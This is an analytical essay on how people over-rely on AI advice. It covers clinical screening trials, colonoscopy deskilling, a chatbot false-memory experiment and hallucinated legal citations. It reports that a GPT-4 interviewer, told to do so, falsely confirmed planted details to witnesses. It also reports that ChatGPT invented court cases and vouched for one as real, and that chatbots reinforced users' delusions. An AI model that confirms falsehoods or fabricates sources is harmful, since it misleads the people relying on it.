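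Clearer wording helps only when the model's confidence indicates whether its answer is likely to be right. On the suspicious conversations in the study by Xu and colleagues, wording that matched GPT-5-mini's confidence would have given people no useful warning. It might even have made them more confident in the errors that the model made with high confidence.

A system can also withhold its worst answers. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people labelled sentences about jackets and laptops. Those who saw wrong suggestions labelled fewer sentences correctly than those who got no suggestion. Without a suggestion, people can still use their own knowledge. But choosing which suggestions to withhold again requires good discrimination between right and wrong ones.

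People's own confidence is also a weak guide to whether their answers are correct. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. Answers they were more confident in were still somewhat more likely to be correct. But someone who reads a colleague's confident "no allergies" can't tell whether the confidence comes from the colleague's memory of the patient or from an AI summary.

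### Questioned by a chatbot

A doctor who has copied a wrong answer from an AI can correct it once she opens the file, but the error is harder to correct if it has changed what she remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Samantha Chan and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether an AI interviewer could change what witnesses remember.

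Two hundred people watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short break playing Pac-Man, 50 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a written survey. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another 50 got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and 50 more got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4 that also commented on their answers. The remaining 50 got no questions at this stage.

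Everyone then took a memory test that included questions about the five false details. All but six people took it again about a week later. The table gives the average share of the false details that people accepted.

| Source of the questions | Same session | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

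Comparing the groups in the first test shows that misleading questions in a survey raised errors by 10.8 points. Asking the same questions in a chat window added another 5.2, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's comments added a further 9.6.

Those comments were deliberately misleading. Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer was consistent with the evidence, and often to add more detail. GPT-4 told one person who agreed that there was a camera that it had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the person for noticing it. When another person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. That person later reported having seen it.

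The experiment therefore shows that confirming a false detail makes people more likely to report it. This fits the study by Wells and Bradfield, in which people who were told they had identified the suspect remembered having a better view of him. The experiment doesn't show that a language model is worse than any other interviewer who gives false confirmation, because no police officer or scripted program made the same comments. An earlier experiment cited by Chan and colleagues found that a social robot giving false information influenced people's memory about as much as a person did.

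A language model makes this kind of interview easier to run. A scripted program would need a prepared comment for every possible reply, but GPT-4 could respond to whatever a witness typed. It could also interview thousands of witnesses, and one badly written instruction would affect all their accounts.

People may also have answered "yes" because they believed the chatbot, not because they remembered the detail. McCloskey and Zaragoza raised a similar objection to earlier studies of misleading information. The test did ask what people had seen, but any answer above the midpoint of a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" counted as a false memory. That could include answers from people who thought the detail only slightly more likely than not.

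Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 interview as with no interview. This finding partly repeats the main result. A false memory scored 1 to 3 points for confidence, but the group with no interview averaged only 0.475, so the average must include zeros for details that people did not accept. A group that accepts more false details will therefore score higher even if its members are no surer of each one. Confidence in true memories did not differ between the groups.

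### How a suggestion becomes a memory

The usual explanation, as with other misleading questions, is a failure of source monitoring. Someone who reads about the robbers' car may picture it outside the shop. A week later, she still remembers that picture alongside real images of the shop from the video, but she may have forgotten that the car came from a chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a suggestion makes this kind of error more likely, and suggest that rewording it each time may make its source even harder to identify. The GPT-4 chatbot did both by mentioning the car in its question and again in its comment.

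The results after a week partly fit this explanation. False memories became more common among people who had answered the survey, as they would if people gradually forgot which details had come from the questions. But false memories also became more common among people who had heard no misleading questions, rising from 10.8% to 20.4%. The first memory test may have caused this increase. It asked everyone whether they had seen a tattoo, for example, and some people may later have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from the test.

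False memories after the GPT-4 interview stayed at about the same level, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that they may be more stable. It is equally accurate to say that false memories increased in the other groups, which narrowed the difference between the GPT-4 group and the group with no interview from about 26 points to 16.

The doctor could make the same mistake with an AI summary. Suppose the patient did mention penicillin eight months ago, but the summary says "no known allergies". She reads it, pictures the visit and imagines him shaking his head when she asked. If she later forgets that she imagined this while reading the summary, she will think her memory independently confirms the summary, when it actually came from it. Nobody has yet shown that summaries do this to doctors, and reading one line is a much weaker suggestion than the GPT-4 interview. But she is also less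 protected than the witnesses, who had watched the robbery only minutes earlier.

Copying of this kind can make the doctor's memory and the AI's summary wrong in the same cases much more often. If her memory were wrong 10% of the time and the summary 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. If she came to remember every error in the summary as fact, both would be wrong in 5% of cases, ten times as many, even though the summary would be no less accurate.

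### From planted errors to everyday use

Researchers plant errors in AI advice so that they have enough errors to measure their effect. If an AI got one answer in a hundred wrong, an experiment with seven questions per person would need thousands of participants to collect a few hundred errors. Shaw and Nave made the AI wrong about half the time, which also let them compare responses to the same question with right and wrong advice, and so separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the question.

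However, like the experiments on human recall, these experiments can't show how often such errors happen in everyday life. For the film quiz, the researchers selected questions that the AI would get wrong, so anyone who followed its advice was almost certain to become less accurate. For the witness interviews, the researchers wrote the instructions that made the AI misleading. Neither experiment shows that people generally judge or remember worse when they use AI.

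Everyday use may be safer than the experiments in some ways. People can look things up, ask a colleague or learn which topics an AI handles badly, which they have little chance to do in a single experimental session. They may also have more than 10 cents at stake. But professionals who have time and good reasons to check still miss errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up. Axios also notes that checking everything can use up the hours that the AI saved. These cases show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is, because nobody reports the errors that writers catch before publication.

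Long conversations could also do more harm than a ten-minute interview. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how false beliefs grew in 19 people's conversations with chatbots, and concludes that each side's messages reinforced the false beliefs in the other's. No researcher planted an error in these conversations. But the 19 people had all experienced relatively severe delusions and had sent their transcripts to a study of harm from chatbots. Their cases can't show how often an ordinary conversation goes this way, or whether the same people would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

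Even correct AI answers can harm learning, which these experiments don't measure. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. It attributes the loss to cognitive surrender, and says that calculators and search engines had not led to a similar decline. A student who copies a correct solution may be less able to spot a wrong one later.

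How often an AI is wrong also affects how carefully people check its answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the AI was wrong so often that an attentive person who checked a few answers would soon have learned to be careful. When an AI is wrong only once in a hundred answers, about 99 of every 100 checks find nothing, so people will probably check less. Each wrong answer may then be more likely to go unnoticed than in the experiments, even though there are far fewer of them.

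## Evidence from screening clinics, endoscopy and courts

Breast cancer is rare among the women radiologists screen. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, doctors found it in fewer than one in 100, either at screening or in the two years afterwards. Across that trial and a German study of routine practice, radiologists had AI support for more than 300,000 women, so screening is a good place to see how radiologists work with AI outside the laboratory.

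### One radiologist instead of two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

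Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. For roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

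The last row of the table comes from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. The counts here are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI support | Double reading |
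| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and raised only seven more false alarms.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and 33 of those were of the lowest grade. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a stricter test, because there should be fewer of them if AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier.

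The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists a reduction in interval cancers among its key takeaways, but also quotes Gommers as saying that the study was not powered to show superiority.

The other headline result is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without:

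338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer found between screenings. Altogether, doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers in the two groups nearly equal. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. The others are presumably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later, or never. Finding any of these cancers raises the measured sensitivity, so sensitivity can't show how many women benefited.

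Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial did not record race or ethnicity or assess cost-effectiveness, and that its results may not apply to other software or less experienced radiologists.

### AI alerts in routine German screening

PRAIM, the German study, kept two radiologists for every woman and let each radiologist choose, for each examination, whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. Some of the co-authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

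The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what the study calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without a warning. If she judged them unsuspicious, an alert showed her the area the software had flagged and prompted her to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They rejected 1,156 and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led them to recall 541 women and diagnose 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have spotted some of them. Radiologists caught fewer cancers that the software had missed. They recalled 1,905 women whose images it had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about one cancer in every 95 recalls, compared with more than one in every three recalls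 after an accepted alert.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI support and 5.7 in the group without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so the worry about detecting harmless cancers applies more strongly here than in MASAI.

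These figures also depend on a large statistical correction. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. During the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software let them zoom into all four images at once, which the AI software at first did not. This left too many healthy women in the AI group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by who the radiologists were and whether the software had tagged the images as normal.

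This correction deals with the bias the researchers knew about. A check for leftover bias found a difference of only 0.8%, but with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. MASAI also found an increase, and it did not need such a correction because a computer had assigned the women at random.

### No group with AI alone

Neither study shows complementarity, because neither had a group in which AI made the decisions alone. Strictly, they don't show augmentation either. MASAI mostly compared one radiologist and an AI with two radiologists, and PRAIM compared pairs of radiologists with and without AI support. These are the right comparisons for a health service choosing between these arrangements, but they don't show whether the radiologists made the AI's decisions better or worse.

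It would also be hard to say what the AI's own decisions were. In PRAIM, the software gave no verdict on about 39% of the examinations in the AI group, which it neither tagged as normal nor included in the safety net. In MASAI, the software gave a score, so somebody would have to choose a cut-off. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. Recalling only the 655 women in the extra-high group would have meant fewer recalls, but would probably have missed some cancers. Radiologists recalled only 39% of those 655 women despite their instructions, so they were clearly not just following the software.

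Researchers can run an AI on old mammograms to estimate how well it does alone. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a commercial model gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions also gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. So the software picked out many cancers that radiologists had missed, which suggests that the two make only some of the same errors. But if only the AI flagged an old mammogram, nobody did a biopsy at the time, so often nobody knows whether the AI was right.

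Eisemann and colleagues simulated one step towards AI deciding alone. They assumed that no radiologist read the examinations tagged as normal, and that all those women got a clear result. Cancer detection was then 16.7% higher than in the control group, rather than 17.6% higher, and recalls were 15% lower. On these numbers, the radiologists' reading of images tagged as normal found very few cancers for the number of recalls it caused. However, the simulation could count only the cancers that radiologists had found, not any that both they and the software had missed.

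### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The comparison with a person working alone can also mislead if using AI changes how people work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000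 colonoscopies.

Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

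The paper discusses several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The later patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but nobody recorded how long they looked. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as they would if those early results had been partly luck.

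The drop was 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists and 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The examinations with AI in the second period give a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. If AI improves detection and only the examinations without it had got worse, those with AI should have had a rate above 28.4%. We would expect lower rates in both groups if the later patients had fewer adenomas, although doctors becoming careless whether the AI was on or off could also explain them.

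Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time can't explain the fall, because the skills of endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience would be unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument counts equally against a loss of skill. It seems more likely that the endoscopists paid less attention on days without AI than that they lost the ability to recognise adenomas.

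Whatever the cause, the result makes trials of AI harder to interpret. In the second period, detection was higher with AI (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), but both rates were lower than in the first period. Someone who saw only the second period would conclude that AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to having it.

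### Later studies of lost skill

Two later studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

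| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Three of the weaker performers in that group did just 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average, so its 36.3% afterwards is weak evidence of a lasting gain. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had learned from the AI or lost skill through it.

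For the experienced endoscopists in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was withdrawn were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway. But the two studies used different measures, and a doctor who had begun to overlook very small adenomas would do worse only on the Polish one. The AI was also permanently withdrawn in the last phase in Norway, whereas in Poland its availability varied from day to day, which might make it easier for doctors to become less attentive.

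*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. None of the three studies was randomised. The Polish result is a good reason to test for lost skill, but on present evidence it is more likely to be specific to those centres and months than a general effect of AI.

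AI's help also seems to depend on how good the doctor already is. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial at nine specialist centres that randomly assigned 757 people with an inherited risk of bowel cancer to colonoscopy with or without AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports another randomised trial, at centres with high detection rates, in which AI was no worse but not clearly better overall. It did help junior endoscopists, and the extra adenomas it helped to find were mostly tiny.

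### Invented cases in court

In screening, a trained reader receives the software's output through a designed procedure, but lawyers began using chatbots without one. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) lists the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) among the first identified cases of AI hallucinations in a court filing.

Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca did not look up the cases because he relied on Schwartz. The airline's lawyers looked for them and reported that they could not find several.

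The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. The lawyers then filed text that ChatGPT had generated and presented it as coming from the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Two lawyers had handled the filing before it reached the court, but neither had checked it against an independent source. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer was no better a check than asking a model the same question twice. A real decision can be found in a legal database within minutes, without the kind of skill a radiologist needs. Neither lawyer looked because Schwartz trusted what ChatGPT had given him and LoDuca trusted Schwartz.

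Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. That is about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day since.

These numbers can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin includes a case only if a court has discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and has generally found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. He leaves out allegations, with a few exceptions, and notes that the number of fake citations must be larger than his count. The count misses every fake citation that the other side overlooked, and every one that a lawyer caught before filing. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and people representing themselves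 have prepared with AI, so there is also no total to divide the count by.

For the same reason, the growth of the list doesn't show that AI is becoming less reliable. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share with an invented case fell by half, the count would still rise by 50%. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, and asks why people haven't since identified more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database lists court decisions, and judges rarely go back to old filings to check their citations.

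The database does show that people in many courts regularly miss the error, years after they should have learned of it from a widely reported case.

### Notes written by machine

The airline's lawyers had a reason to look for mistakes and a legal database to check. A doctor who approves an AI-written consultation note often has no such reason and no record to check the note against. Transcription software can add words that nobody spoke, and the model that turns the transcript into a note can make further errors. Unless the clinic keeps the recording, the doctor can only compare the note with what she remembers.

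Her review then depends on her own recall, which the draft may already have shaped. Dropped details are the hardest to notice because nothing on the page shows that they are missing. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the note is right.

It is fairer to compare such notes with the ones doctors write from memory, which also contain errors, than with perfect notes. Researchers could do this by recording consultations, having some doctors write their own notes and others edit AI drafts, and checking both against the recordings. They would need several reviewers, because the clinicians in the *OmitEHR* study often disagreed about which omissions mattered.

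### Differences from the laboratory

The screening results look better than those of most experiments, perhaps partly because radiologists in both MASAI and PRAIM looked at the images themselves before any mark or alert showed them where to look. People in the film quiz, by contrast, could read the AI's answer before thinking of their own. MASAI's radiologists did know the risk score beforehand, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more alert when scores were high and less ready to raise false alarms when scores were low.

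Radiologists in PRAIM also rejected about half of the alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, and finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

Rare targets change how researchers have to measure success. In MASAI's double-reading group, 262 women had a cancer that radiologists found and 93 had an interval cancer. Another 765 had a false alarm. Counting errors as in the laboratory gives:

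Double reading: (765 + 93) / 52,872 = 1.6% wrong

Telling every woman she is healthy: (262 + 93) / 52,872 = 0.7% wrong

Screening would score lower on accuracy than doing nothing, so defining complementarity as higher accuracy is of little use here, although it works for 100 balanced yes-or-no questions. A fair test would have to set how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer detected, or show that the radiologist and AI together found more cancers than either did alone, without raising more false alarms.

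Training and fixed procedures probably helped too, but neither guarantees much. Lawyers are trained to check citations, yet some still don't. PRAIM's radiologists had a procedure but worked around it when the zoom function was missing. No laboratory study would have revealed this.

Clinical work differs from the reasoning experiments most of all in its feedback. In the experiments, people who were paid and learned at once whether they had been right became better at rejecting wrong advice. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI from the test results of women they had recalled. Radiologists can learn from those results which alarms were false, but not whether they missed a cancer in the women they sent home. A missed cancer may take two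 years to appear, by which time another clinic may be treating the patient. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may never find out.

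## Ways of combining judgements that have been tested

Radiologists and endoscopists rarely learn what they have missed, so a hospital can't rely on experience to teach them when to trust an AI. But it can decide whether the clinician or the AI answers first, what each is shown of the other's answer, and who settles disagreements. In some of the procedures researchers have tested, one person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. Other procedures combine the person's and the AI's answers by a rule or bring in another person.

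### Recording the person's answer first

The simplest change is to have the person write down an answer before the AI's answer appears. She can then compare the advice with a record of what she thought before it could influence her.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who answers first, the doctor or the AI. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 were randomly assigned to see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, without AI, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also compared the doctor's analysis with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

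| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case compared with 688. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds.

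Answering first took the doctors a little longer and did not make them more accurate. The AI scored higher than they did, so following it more closely would probably have helped them. Following a worse AI more closely could have done harm, as it did in the film quiz.

In the trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor went first, it received her answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the AI should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

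Nor does a recorded answer stop people from moving towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Researchers measure the effect as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that she copied it. The average was 0.51, whereas advice from another person usually gets a weight of about a third. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

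An expert who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate may end up with a more accurate answer, since an average can be more accurate than either estimate. But if the AI makes a large error, half of that error ends up in the final answer. A hospital that records each expert's first estimate can see how far the AI moved it and whether the change helped.

### Making people pause or commit

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for a step that interrupts a quick judgement while someone is making it. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three of them with AI advice. Depending on the version, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

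The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. For the others, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. The table gives the share of correct choices for the three forcing versions and for two ordinary ones, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

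| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. But they still did much worse on meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ clearly from one another.

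Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, which suggests that people did about 5 points worse on the meals the AI got right. They had probably become more willing to reject advice in general, without getting much better at recognising which advice was wrong. (This calculation is rough, because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted.)

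The participants found the forcing versions more complex. They also tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they used versions they liked and trusted more. A hospital that chose software based on staff preference might therefore choose a version that encouraged over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't when a correct answer had to include both the right ingredient and the best substitute. When it only had to include the right ingredient, the two groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

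The experiment took place before chatbots were common. Later work is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can reduce performance.

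Extra work can also distract people from the error. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's answers to specialist questions, some with research guidelines that an AI had written. The guidelines did not help overall, and in the study's first wave, people who had them did worse than people who didn't. The paper suggests that the guidelines may have divided people's attention or led them in unhelpful directions. Paying people to be accurate is another way to encourage effort, but in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, it only partly offset the harm from wrong answers.

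### Wording that expresses uncertainty

An AI system can use more tentative wording when its answer is less likely to be right. This takes the reader almost no extra time and can help her choose what to check.

As an invented example, suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. It uses doubtful wording for 20 answers, and 9 of those are wrong. A doctor who checks only those 20 can find 9 errors, whereas she would expect to find 3 if she checked 20 answers at random. The other 6 errors are among the 80 confidently worded answers, which she may now be less likely to check.

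The benefit therefore depends on how well the AI's doubtful wording separates errors from correct answers. If the wording appeared at random, she would again find only about 3 errors, and the remaining 12 would look safer.

The evidence on whether people use these signals well is mixed too. In the meal experiment, one of the ordinary versions showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but people who saw it did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation. *First Impressions* cites a study in which a confidence score helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but someone who doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing confidence made no clear difference.

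### Explanations people can check

An AI's explanations should help people notice faulty reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Buçinca and colleagues write that people seem to form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of examining each explanation. The researchers cite evidence that simply providing an explanation can increase trust and over-reliance.

Their own experiment shows how this might happen. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave figures for how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, the figures were no help in finding the mistake, because they concerned the wrong ingredient. But the list lacked the most important ingredient, so anyone who compared it with the photograph could have noticed the mistake. People still chose the right ingredient for only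 8% of these meals.

An explanation is most useful when checking it is much easier than solving the problem. If an AI summary lists a penicillin allergy and links to the letter that reports the rash, the doctor can check the claim in seconds. "No known allergies" is harder to support, because no single passage proves it. The software could list the documents it searched and any it could not read, such as a scanned letter. A fluent paragraph about the patient's uncomplicated history would sound reassuring but would not help the doctor check the claim.

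The software can also give a person information to weigh without making a prediction. Ferrario and colleagues mention such systems, and the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues supports this approach, but it takes longer than accepting an answer because the person has to read the evidence and reach a conclusion.

### Pooling independent answers

After people and AI have each answered, a formula can combine their answers, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had provided 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

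Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = Σ wⱼ / rⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight given to judge j, and rⱼ is the position of the diagnosis in that judge's list. Suppose a physician has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2 (invented numbers). The physician lists only pulmonary embolism, while the model lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6 and pneumonia scores 1.2, so the physician's answer wins because the model also listed it.

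The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this with different splits. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases. Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

This worked because physicians and models often missed different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. So even for the model that missed the fewest, the physician had listed the missing diagnosis in at least 10% of all cases (0.34 × 0.30). The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model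 was less likely than a physician to list a diagnosis the first had missed.

However, no physician used the pooled diagnoses to treat a patient. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many ordinary ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what doctors could expect in practice. Newer models have since replaced all five. Adding physicians helped the best model least, so the benefit may now be smaller, though that depends on which errors the newer models still make.

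Pooling needs past cases with known answers, and several people's time if the group is large. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs at most two people and no record of past performance. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides between the two answers.

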